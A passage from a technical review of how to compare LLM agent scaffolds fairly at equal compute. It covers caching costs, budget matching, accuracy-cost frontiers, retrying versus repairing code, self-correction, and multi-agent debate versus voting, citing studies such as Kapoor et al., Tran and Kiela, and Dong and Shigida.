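If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price (c = 0.1), deleting 5,000 cached tokens from a prompt saves the equivalent of 500 full-price tokens per call. If another 20,000 tokens follow the deleted ones, the next call has to process those at full price instead of reading them from the cache, which adds a one-time cost equivalent to 18,000 full-price tokens. The deletion breaks even after 36 more calls, so it loses money if the agent finishes sooner.

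The saving from caching may also differ between identical runs. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a software repair scaffold that restarts from intermediate steps of earlier attempts. The paper reports costs with explicit caching, in which the program specifies what to store, because the default caching of commercial models doesn't always save the same amount. Restarted attempts share long beginnings and so gain a lot from explicit caching, which a fair cost comparison would also use for the baseline.

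Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests reporting a weighted token count next to the raw one. New input tokens have a weight of one, and the researcher states the weights for cached input and output. He also warns that a provider's counts can omit cached tokens. The raw total should therefore come from a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

### Dollars for buyers, tokens for researchers

Dollars are the natural unit for someone choosing a product, because a bill already includes every discount. Scientific comparisons need a more stable unit. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers usually compare models by parameter count or training compute. Those measures are the same for two scaffolds around the same model, so token counts are a better choice there. Token counts stay valid when prices change, and anyone with a price list can convert them to dollars.

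Kapoor and colleagues ask that evaluations meant for buyers include input and output token counts as well as the dollar cost, so that readers can recalculate the cost later. They also built a small web page that does the calculation. Those two counts were a reasonable request in 2024 but are no longer enough for agents that rely on caching, because the same number of input tokens can cost very different amounts depending on how many were in the cache. *Context Has a Price* reports three token streams separately.

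A correct price can still mislead a buyer if the benchmark differs from ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, which tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels. The benchmark puts all the questions about a novel into one prompt, so the model processes the book only once. A system that retrieves only relevant passages then costs half as much as one that reads everything. But readers tend to ask one question at a time. The full-text system has to process the novel again for each question, which makes retrieval more than 20 times cheaper at roughly equal accuracy. Caching should now narrow that gap when the questions come in quick succession.

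### Equal limits and equal use

Many studies match budgets by setting a shared cap, an upper limit that applies to both systems. The systems may still use different amounts unless both reach the cap.

Tran and Kiela's results include both situations. They gave a single call and several multi-agent systems the same cap on thinking tokens, which the multi-agent systems divided among their agents. One of these was an ensemble, in which several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer. With Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on questions that require several facts, the average use was as follows:

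| Cap on thinking tokens | Used by the single call | Used by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,307 | 5,571 |

A single call stops when it has an answer, and so does each worker in the ensemble, but every worker works through the question from the beginning. At the highest cap, the ensemble therefore used more than four times as many thinking tokens as the single call under the same nominal budget. Tran and Kiela state this limitation. It doesn't weaken their main finding, that a single agent generally matches or beats several, because the single agent used fewer tokens. If the ensemble had won at that cap, its extra tokens could have explained the win.

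Even use is hard to establish when a company controls the counting. Tran and Kiela also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which have a setting for the thinking budget. Google's documentation describes the setting as a guide, not a hard limit. For each run they recorded the budget they had requested, the number of thinking tokens that Google's interface reported, and the length of the reasoning text that it returned. They converted that text to tokens at a rate of ten tokens for every seven words. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each take four steps of reasoning, the three figures were far apart:

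| System | Requested | Reported | Visible (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 10,000 | 1,687 | 359 |
| Single call with a prompt for longer thinking | 10,000 | 3,000 | 479 |
| Sequential agents | 10,000 | 1,681 | 977 |
| Debate | 10,000 | 4,390 | 1,686 |

In the sequential system, a planner splits the question into steps, one agent works on each step, and a final call puts together the answer. This system used almost exactly as many tokens as the single call by the reported count, but 2.7 times as many by the visible text. When the single call's requested budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, its visible text grew only from 354 to 359 tokens, while its reported count rose from 637 to 1,687.

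Tran and Kiela suggest that the reported count may include reasoning that the interface never shows. If so, the visible text understates the computation, and the reported count is the better measure. They could not check this, so they matched the requested budgets, which they call the only quantity a researcher can control directly. Matching requested budgets makes the comparison repeatable but doesn't ensure equal computation. In the second row of the table, an instruction to consider several interpretations before answering raised the reported use by almost 80% under the same requested budget. The experiments with open-weight models are firmer evidence because the researchers could count the thinking tokens themselves.

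### What an unequal comparison can still show

No comparison can match every resource. A debate and a vote that use the same number of tokens will still differ in how many calls they make and how long they take. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's framework sets out which conclusions can still be drawn from an unequal comparison.

*PACE* records six quantities for each system: thinking tokens, total tokens, dollars, elapsed time, independent samples, and tool and verifier calls. Each quantity is labeled controlled if the researchers enforced the same budget or limit, approximately matched if it stayed within known bounds, unmatched if they measured it but let it differ, and unreported otherwise. The framework compares the quantities separately instead of adding them up, because there is no fixed way to convert between a second of waiting and a run of the test suite. Before seeing the results, researchers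 also have to declare which quantities they intend to match, so that they can't choose the one that makes their system look best.

The framework also sorts baselines into four categories. Category A is a single call. Category B combines two or more independent samples without checking that any resource is equal. Category C holds both sides to the same stated limit, such as a cap on thinking tokens or an amount of money. Category D measures the plain model at a range of budgets and compares the scaffold with the plain model at the budget the scaffold used. The letters describe how a comparison was designed and don't rank the baselines by strength. For example, Tran and Kiela's comparison belongs to Category C because both sides had the same cap, even though their actual use differed by a factor of four.

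What a result shows then depends on which side used more:

| | The scaffold scores higher | The baseline scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline used at least as much | Gain over this baseline | Undecided |
| Baseline used no more | Undecided | No gain from the design |

If both sides used exactly the same amount of a resource, the comparison is informative whichever side wins. If the researchers declared several resources, the condition has to hold for each one. If the baseline used more tokens but fewer test runs, a win for the scaffold is inconclusive.

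This rule follows from the definition of P(B) as the best score the plain model can reach on the scaffold's budget B. P(B) is at least as high as the score of any baseline that used no more than B. If such a baseline did as well as the scaffold, then S − P(B), the part of the scaffold's score due to its design, cannot be positive. Choi and colleagues' debate fails by this rule because the vote that beat it also used a smaller budget.

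A win for the scaffold proves less. If the baseline's budget was at least as large as the scaffold's, a smaller budget can't explain the loss, but there may be a better way to spend that budget on the plain model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore limits the claim to a gain over the particular baseline.

More budget can also make a baseline worse. In the 80/30 example, a vote of three scored 55.6% and a vote of seven 54.6%. A scaffold that uses the same budget as seven samples and scores 55% beats the vote of seven, but only because the baseline had to use its whole budget on votes. To prevent this, *PACE* tests a claimed gain against the highest score the vote reached at any size up to the scaffold's budget. Here that score is 55.6%, so the scaffold loses.

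A scaffold and its baseline can also have the same average cost but different costs on individual tasks. The scaffold may stop early on easy tasks and work for a long time on hard ones, while the baseline draws the same number of samples for every task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes matching each task separately, by drawing baseline samples until their total cost equals the scaffold's cost on that task. This match is stricter, but it also lets the baseline benefit from how the scaffold distributes work across tasks.

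### Accuracy at every budget

The alternative to a single matched budget is to plot accuracy against compute. Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 for seven ways of prompting a model, most of which had looked better than simpler methods in earlier papers. They used 100 questions from each of five datasets, covering mathematics, common sense and questions that require several facts. Each method could use up to about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, which allowed 20 samples for self-consistency or 18 calls for a debate with six debaters and three rounds.

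Self-consistency beat the debate and most of the other methods at equal budgets on four of the five datasets. On HotpotQA it did about as well as the debate, and a variant that asks the model to plan before each sampled answer did better. The debate's first six calls are six independent answers, the same as in self-consistency, so the two curves coincide up to that point. Afterwards the debate improved more slowly per call, and each call used more tokens because the debaters read one another's answers.

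A small gap on one dataset means little with only 100 questions, but the agreement across datasets is more convincing. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now very old, but the study showed early on that changing the budget could reverse published rankings.

Wang and colleagues also found an exception with Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several partial solutions and has the model judge which ones to continue. They tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, it beat self-consistency by a wide margin even at equal budgets, because self-consistency stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, it did considerably worse than self-consistency. Tree of Thoughts also needs a large budget before it produces good results, so a comparison at a small budget would have missed its advantage.

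A plot of this kind shows which systems are worth considering. One system dominates another if it is at least as accurate and costs no more, and is strictly better in one of the two respects. The systems that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier. Simhadri drew such frontiers for agents that use search tools, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash. On HotpotQA, the averages over three repetitions with 500 questions each were as follows:

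| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the agent | 38.3% | 9,162 |
| One run, then a revision of the answer | 39.2% | 12,399 |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4% | 27,846 |
| Three runs that the model merges into one answer | 42.8% | 35,398 |
| Up to seven runs, with criticism after each (Reflexion) | 46.0% | 46,567 |

The vote dominates the merged answer because it is more accurate and cheaper. The other four methods are on the frontier, but Reflexion's place there is doubtful. In this experiment, the program checked each of Reflexion's answers against the true one and stopped when it was correct, which it did not do for the other methods. Simhadri says that Reflexion's accuracy and cost would both differ in actual use.

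Kapoor and colleagues apply a stricter test. They require the frontier to be convex, meaning that it has no dents, because anyone can mix two systems at random. Suppose a program randomly sends 17% of the questions to the vote and the rest to a single run. On average it uses about 12,400 tokens per question and answers 39.4% correctly. The revision method uses the same number of tokens on average and scores 39.2%, just below the mixture. The difference of 0.2 points is far smaller than the variation between repetitions, which was about two points for both single-run methods, so it is reasonable to conclude that revision showed no advantage over random mixing on this benchmark. However, the mixture matches revision only in average token use, and someone with a strict limit of 15,000 tokens for every question couldn't use it.

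The shape of the frontier also depends on the tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems where the agent hardly needs its tools, the revision method scored 85.9% with 4,752 tokens, while the vote scored 79.2% with 11,434. On HotpotQA, revision did not beat the vote on both accuracy and tokens. Simhadri suspects that repeating whole runs uses tokens inefficiently when each run has to search for and read the same documents again.

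Reporting only one result per system hides how much the last few percentage points of accuracy cost. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Tree of Thoughts solved 76% of 100 puzzles for $159.87 when GPT-4 both proposed and judged the partial solutions. With the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the judge, it solved 72% for $33.53. A reader who saw only the first result wouldn't know that the method could solve nearly as many puzzles for about a fifth of the money.

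Testing at only one budget can also reverse the ranking. At a cap of 100 thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela's sequential agents were more accurate on average than the single call, but the single call led at every higher cap. A hundred tokens are too few for either system to reason usefully, so that result is weak evidence of how the two would compare in practice.

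## Do agents that test and revise beat repeated independent attempts?

Many scaffolds run the program a model has written, show the model what went wrong and ask for a correction, so each attempt builds on the one before. A simpler system could use the same compute budget for independent attempts and keep the first one that passes the tests. Both systems use the tests to decide when to stop, so comparing them shows whether revising a program works better than starting again.

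### Simple retries on HumanEval

In April 2024 Kapoor and colleagues reran three agents with some of the best reported scores on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. All three run the model's code on the example tests in the problem description and respond when it fails. Reflexion has the model write down why the program failed before it tries again. LDB has a model debug the program by following its execution step by step. LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions.

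The three baselines only call a model again, without showing it the failed program. Retry makes up to five calls at temperature zero, where the output still varies a little, and stops when a program passes the example tests. Warming does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 and then 0.5, so that later programs differ more. Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4. Kapoor and colleagues ran every system five times. This table gives the average accuracy, the range over the five runs and the average cost of all 164 problems, with GPT-4 as the model in each agent:

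| System | Accuracy | Range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 call | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

LDB beat warming by a fraction of one problem and cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. LATS and Reflexion both scored lower on average than a single GPT-4 call. Escalation did too, because a cheap model's wrong program sometimes passes the example tests, so the problem never reaches GPT-4. But escalation beat LDB with GPT-3.5, which scored 80.2% and cost more than twice as much. Kapoor and colleagues also tested older versions of the models, in case the newer ones had seen the problems in training, and got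 similar results.

They concluded that nobody had shown that debugging or reflection caused the agents' high scores. They left open whether these techniques work, and noted that they might help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. HumanEval leaves little room to detect an improvement, since a single GPT-4 call fails on only about 17 of the problems.

### Repairing a draft or writing a new one

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had already made a similar comparison on harder problems. Their system draws several first drafts and stops if one passes all the tests. Otherwise the model explains why each draft failed and writes a repaired version. Each draft or repair counts as one program, and the baseline draws the same number of independent programs.

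Whether repair beat independent attempts depended on how the system divided its budget between drafts and repairs. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and competition questions, GPT-4's pass rate with ten drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times its pass rate with 20 independent programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times the pass rate with 22 independent programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one close enough to a correct solution to repair.

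Repair helped more on difficult problems. GPT-3.5 gained very little from repair on APPS overall, but its pass rate on the competition-level problems was up to 34% higher than the baseline's. Easy problems are easy both to repair and to solve from scratch, so it is hard to predict which method will do better on a given set of tasks. Counting programs leaves out the tokens spent on explanations, which favours repair, but Olausson and colleagues found the same overall trends when they counted tokens.

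Poor explanations seem to have been the main obstacle. Sixteen programmers wrote explanations for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, and GPT-4 then used these explanations to try to repair the programs. The success rate was 52.6%, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own explanations. On a quick reading, 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 were inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 by the programmers. A model that diagnoses its mistakes better should therefore gain more from repair, so these results may not hold for current models.

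Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated two things that a repair prompt usually combines, the failed program and the test results. The experiment used three small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 short Python problems, with up to eight retries after the first attempt. The share of problems solved was as follows:

| What the retry prompt adds to the problem | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
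| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program, notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program, test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test results, request for a diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the problems on its first attempt. Retrying with test results seems to add 12.2 points to that figure, but it scored 6.1 points lower than the same number of fresh attempts. Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every model size, so a larger token budget can't explain their lead. For the 7B model, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

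Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a tendency to make small changes to the earlier program instead of looking for a different approach. When the prompt included the failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it did not. Adding solutions to other problems to the prompt made no measurable difference, so longer prompts alone don't seem to be the cause. Two DeepSeek models showed the same pattern, and across both families the loss was smaller for models with better first attempts. This suggests that the leading models would lose little or nothing, but Verma didn't test any of them.

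*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in much larger models. When models were asked to find the lowest point of an unknown function, their next proposal was always close to the best point so far, whatever the prompt said about strategy. The models also wrote programs for graphics processors over several rounds of feedback. The share of correct programs generally rose with each round in CUDA, a widely used language, but fell in TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code. Feedback may therefore help mainly when the model knows the language well enough to act on it.

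Some recent papers still compare revision with a single attempt. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports that a small Llama model solved 76.6 HumanEval problems working alone and 94.0 with test results. *A-ProS* (2026) reports relative gains of 74% to 174% on programming contest problems between the first attempt and the third revision. These gains combine the effects of feedback and extra attempts. Verma's experiment shows that extra attempts alone can account for the whole gain, at least in small models.

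Repeated sampling isn't always the best simple baseline. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares code evolution systems, which improve a population of programs over many rounds, with two simple baselines. One is repeated sampling, and the other shows the model random earlier programs that ran successfully. In the search for better mathematical bounds, the simple and complex methods performed about equally when they searched the same space of programs. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that these baselines don't consistently beat the evolution systems AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain, and that they do worse in the three domains it examines. It proposes another simple method and reports better results with it than with repeated sampling. If that result holds, repeated sampling underestimates the plain model's P(B) in those domains.

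### Revising without outside feedback

Some scaffolds ask a model to review its own answer with no tests to run. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced the reported success of two such methods, one of them Reflexion, to a stopping rule based on the true answers, which protected correct answers from revision. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with and without this help:

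| Model and benchmark | First answer | Review, stopping when correct | Review without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, so it is possible to calculate how much the stopping rule alone raises the score. If a program replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, two guesses among the remaining four would find the correct answer half the time, and GPT-3.5's score would rise from 75.8% to 87.9%. The reviews reached 89.7%, less than two points more than random guessing with the same stopping rule.

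Without the help, accuracy fell in every row because the models couldn't reliably identify which of their answers were correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues also compared debate with majority voting on GSM8K, using nine GPT-3.5 responses for each. Debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%.

In another case, the improvement came from the wording of the prompt. An earlier study asked a model to write text using a list of 20 to 30 concepts, but only the review prompt made clear that the text had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, review raised the share of listed concepts included in the text from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, a single call included 81.8% of the concepts, and review lowered that to 75.1%.

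Huang and colleagues don't extend this criticism to outside feedback. They recommend using test results, search engines or calculators where these are available.

### Single calls against an agent on Codeforces

In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) tested a full agent with outside feedback on harder problems. The 216 problems came from three difficulty divisions of Codeforces, a programming contest website. All were newer than the models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Every method had the same limit of $2 per problem in one comparison and 50 model calls per problem in another.

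The simplest method made independent calls, each producing a complete solution. The second was a single run of SWE-agent, adapted for programming contests, with a terminal for compiling and testing code. The third split the budget equally among three SWE-agent runs, to see whether fresh starts would help an agent with the same tools.

Independent calls solved more problems than either agent method at every dollar budget, for every model and division. They also solved more with the same number of calls, so the cost of the agents' longer prompts doesn't explain the gap. The gap was widest on small budgets and narrowed only slightly on larger ones.

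The scoring favours resampling. A problem counts as solved if the website's automatic judge accepts any attempt, so the independent calls receive a pass@k score with a highly reliable verifier. The agent could also submit repeatedly, and was instructed to continue until the judge accepted a solution. But 50 independent calls yield 50 submissions, while an agent with 50 calls will usually make fewer because it uses many of them to edit, compile and test. Without such a judge, an agent that has tested its own program might do better.

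Dong and Shigida had GPT-4.1 classify the problems in the agent's unsuccessful runs. The most common category, at 19.3%, was an algorithm too slow for the task. Another 7.4% involved cycling through similar wrong approaches, which resembles the anchoring Verma describes. The analysis covers only the agent, so it doesn't show whether single calls choose slow algorithms less often.

The experiment used only one agent framework, SWE-agent, and Dong and Shigida acknowledge that a scaffold more specialized for contests might do better. They cite work by OpenAI in which models with a terminal checked a fast program against a slow but simple one. An agent that does this systematically could catch errors that SWE-agent missed.

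### Log failure likelihood per dollar

Dong and Shigida also propose a measure for comparing a cheap method that often fails with an expensive one that fails less. Suppose one attempt at a task costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent. A budget of C dollars pays for C/c attempts. The probability that they all fail is

(1 − p)^(C/c) = e^(−Cm), with m = −ln(1 − p)/c

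With a budget of C dollars, the chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − e^(−Cm), where m is the negative log of an attempt's failure probability divided by the attempt's cost in dollars. For a given budget, this chance depends only on m and rises with it. Dong and Shigida prove that if the budget is large compared with the cost of an attempt, the best plan is to spend all of it on the method with the highest m.

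Take an agent that costs $1.00 per run and succeeds 60% of the time, and a single call that costs $0.10 and succeeds 15% of the time:

- Agent: −ln(0.40)/1.00 = 0.92
- Single call: −ln(0.85)/0.10 = 1.63

The single call has the higher score although it fails much more often. Ten calls cost as much as one agent run, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The agent would have to succeed more than 80% of the time to be worth its price here.

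Successes per dollar, p/c, is a simpler measure but can rank methods wrongly when the budget is fixed. Suppose one method costs $1.00 and succeeds 90% of the time, and another costs $0.50 and succeeds 50% of the time. The cheaper method has more successes per dollar, 1.0 against 0.9. But a dollar buys only two attempts with it, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Ranking by m gives the correct order, with 2.30 for the more expensive method and 1.39 for the cheaper one. Successes per dollar is the right measure for someone who will keep paying until an attempt succeeds, because the expected cost is then c/p.

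### When the tasks differ in difficulty

The formula applies to a single task with a fixed success probability, as Dong and Shigida point out. It can be badly wrong when p is an average over a benchmark. Suppose the call's 15% success rate is an average of 30% on half the tasks and zero on the other half. Ten calls solve 97% of the tasks in the first half and none in the second, or 49% overall. The agent solves 60% for the same dollar, and more calls can't close the gap because they can never solve more than 50%.

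The error always overstates the benefit of repetition. Repetition helps less on a mixture of easy and hard tasks than on equally hard tasks with the same average success rate, because extra attempts are mostly unnecessary on easy tasks and mostly fail on very hard ones. The agent's 60% may also be an average over unequal tasks, but this doesn't matter for a single run. A comparison based on m therefore needs a separate estimate of p for each task, which takes many repeated attempts. The main Codeforces result avoids this error because it counts the problems each method solved.

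On a mix of easier and harder tasks, combining the two methods can beat either one alone. Suppose a program makes up to five calls and runs the agent only if they all fail. Suppose also that the agent solves 60% of tasks of either kind, even among those where the calls failed. The program then solves 93% of the easier half and 60% of the harder half, or 77% overall. Some tasks cost $1.50, but many never reach the agent, so the average is about $0.97. The escalation baseline on HumanEval works similarly.

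### Best-of-3 for research ideas

*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares revision with repetition on proposing a research hypothesis, a task that has no correct answer. Three other models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on qualities such as originality and feasibility. The basic agent searches the scientific literature before it writes. An extended version also simulates its proposal in a thought experiment, receives criticism from a panel of model calls, and revises.

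The extended agent made about 21 model calls per hypothesis, roughly three times as many as the basic one. Mo and colleagues therefore added a baseline of three independent runs of the basic agent and kept the hypothesis with the highest rating. Over 173 combinations of model and research topic, the average ratings were:

| Method | Model calls | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One basic run | about 7 | 5.31 |
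| One run with simulation and revision | about 21 | 5.55 |
| Best of three basic runs | about 21 | 6.10 |

The best-of-3 baseline clearly beat the extended agent with three of the four models and tied with the fourth. However, the table reports the same ratings that were used to select the best of the three hypotheses, so part of the baseline's 6.10 comes from picking whichever hypothesis the raters happened to overrate. Mo and colleagues say this makes the score an upper bound on the value of the extra computation, because a real user would not have these raters. A random choice among the three would average about 5.31, so a realistic selector would probably score between 5.31 and 6.10. The extended agent's 5.55 is in that range, so it may or may not beat best-of-3 with a realistic selector.

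### Tasks that require interaction

In HumanEval, APPS and Codeforces problems, the prompt contains all the information a fresh attempt needs. Independent attempts fail when the prompt leaves out necessary information that the model can't guess.

This happens when a task has hidden state, which is information the agent can get only by acting. An agent repairing a server has to run commands to find out which service has stopped, and an agent booking a trip has to search to see which seats are left. It also happens in large code repositories if nobody has selected the relevant files, as with the sympy bug that a single call couldn't locate from the report alone. If one call has almost no chance of success, m is close to zero however cheap the call is. Dong and Shigida therefore limit their conclusion to self-contained problems and say that agents have clear advantages in software engineering,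 where finding files, editing them and running tests are unavoidable.

In other tasks, the useful feedback depends on the model's own earlier choices, so nobody can put it into the prompt in advance. Mo and colleagues tested something close to this by having 28 models write hypotheses on ten research topics. They recorded the papers each model found when it searched for itself, then gave the titles and abstracts to the same model in a single prompt. The resulting hypotheses received an average rating of 4.80, about the same as the 4.72 for hypotheses based on a reading list the researchers had compiled. When the models did the searching, the average was 5.06. Choosing what to read next may therefore help more than receiving a finished list. But the searching agent made several calls and the others only one, so extra computation could also explain the difference. A best-of-n baseline for the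 single prompt would help to separate these explanations.

When a task does require interaction, the choice is between continuing an agent's run and starting a new one. Suppose the $1.00 agent that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed 40% of the time if stopped at $0.50. Its m is 1.02 with the $0.50 limit and 0.92 with the $1.00 limit, and at least one of two short runs succeeds 64% of the time for the same total of $1.00. On an easy Codeforces problem, Dong and Shigida found that an agent's cost grew roughly with the square of the number of calls, because each call has to read a longer history. They recommend finding the run length with the highest m and restarting the agent at that point. This assumes a verifier that can recognise the successful run.

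## Do several cooperating agents beat one agent on the same budget?

A multi-agent system is a scaffold in which at least one model call receives the output of a separate line of work. Restarting an agent doesn't qualify, because the new run receives nothing from the old one. Developers hope that the agents will correct one another's mistakes or divide the labour. But several agents also use far more computation than one, so a fair test has to give the single agent the same budget.

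### Three common designs

In a debate, copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a vote or a judge decides the final answer.

Mixture-of-agents arranges its model calls in layers. Several proposers in the first layer answer the question independently. Each proposer in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes a better one, and a single aggregator in the last layer writes the final answer.

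In a planner-worker system, such as Anthropic's research system, a planner splits the task into parts, workers carry them out in parallel or one after another, and a final call combines the results.

### The argument from lost information

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as several. The argument has four steps:

1. Let Y be the correct answer, and let C be everything a single agent can read, including the question and its own reasoning so far.
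2. In a multi-agent system, the agent that answers reads messages M from the other agents. They wrote M on the basis of C, perhaps with some randomness, and had no other source of information about Y.
3. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about something else. M therefore contains at most as much information about Y as C does, or in symbols I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
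4. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M. Anyone who has C can produce M from it, just as the other agents did, and then apply whatever rule works best on M.

Suppose a worker agent reads a long report and passes on a one-paragraph summary. If the summary omits a date needed to answer the question, no later agent can recover it, while a single agent with the full report still has it.

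The theorem assumes an ideal reader, but real models overlook facts in long or confusing texts, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The theorem compares the messages M only with the whole of C. If a model effectively uses only part of C, M may contain more information about Y than that part does, and a multi-agent system could then win.

The argument also leaves out the work of computing an answer. A 300-digit number determines its own prime factors, so a message that states one of them adds no information in this sense, but it would greatly help anyone who has to find them. A model's own reasoning adds no information either, since the model derives it from the question. Yet in Tran and Kiela's experiment, the single call's average accuracy rose from 29.0% to 42.1% when the cap on its thinking went from 100 tokens to 2,000. A model that gains from its own reasoning might also gain from reading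 another agent's.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem for agents that all receive the same evidence, and says that it doesn't determine whether debate or voting is better at equal tokens. The theorem also doesn't count against designs in which the last agent reads the full context as well as the messages, because that agent has lost no information. The argument is a good reason to look for information loss when agents work from summaries, but only experiments can show which design is better.

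### Five designs against one call

Tran and Kiela tested four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from MuSiQue and FRAMES, two datasets whose questions require several facts. A separate model graded the answers.

The five multi-agent designs shared the single call's cap on thinking tokens among their agents. Two were planner-worker systems, with workers in sequence or in parallel. A third gave four agents different roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. The others were a debate between two agents and the ensemble of independent workers with a judge. The average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and dataset was:

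| Cap on thinking tokens | Single call | Sequential workers | Parallel workers | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
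| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At the smallest cap, 100 tokens, four of the five multi-agent designs beat the single call, and debate beat it by eight points. But 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning, and the agents may have done some of their reasoning in messages that didn't count toward the cap.

At caps of 500 tokens and above, the single call has the highest average accuracy, but its lead shrinks from 3.0 points at a cap of 1,000 to 0.3 points at 10,000. At the highest caps, accuracy is nearly tied, and the single call's advantage is that it uses fewer thinking tokens. When Tran and Kiela removed the cap and tested several Gemini versions on MuSiQue, the single call still matched or slightly beat the sequential workers, including with the strongest versions.

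Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue was an exception to the average results. Debate scored three to five points higher than the single call at every cap from 500 tokens up. At 5,000 tokens, for example, it scored 47.0% against 41.9%. Prompting the single call to weigh several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so some of debate's lead probably came from extra thinking, which the budget setting for Gemini models does not strictly limit.

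Tran and Kiela also read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions. Only the single call was right on 124 of them, and only the sequential workers were right on 72, a difference too large to be luck. The workers considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question. This breadth helped when the single call had not looked far enough, but it often led the workers away from what the question asked. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the workers' reasoning but not in their final answer. This is only weak evidence of the information loss that the theorem describes, because the single call, which passes no messages, also dropped a correct answer in 9 of the 72 cases that it lost.

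### Debate against voting

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi rechecked Choi and colleagues' experiment, in which a majority vote used less computation than debate and beat it by about three points on average. Debate did no better than the vote in eight of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. It scored higher in the other six, but with more computation, so those wins do not show that the debating itself helped.

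*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) matches the number of calls instead. Three small models debated for three rounds, and the baseline was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Debate scored 3.3 points higher than a single answer on GSM8K, 6.6 higher on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), and 5.7 higher on CommonSenseQA. Against the nine-answer vote, it showed no measurable gain on GSM8K or MMLU and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonSenseQA. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange, with accuracy rising from 84.6% to 87.2% between one round and two, then staying flat up to five.

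*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average under the same compute limit. Debate had many individual wins and losses, which largely cancelled out.

A simple model of revision helps to explain why the effect is small and can go either way. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, the expected change is

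(1 − p)a − pb

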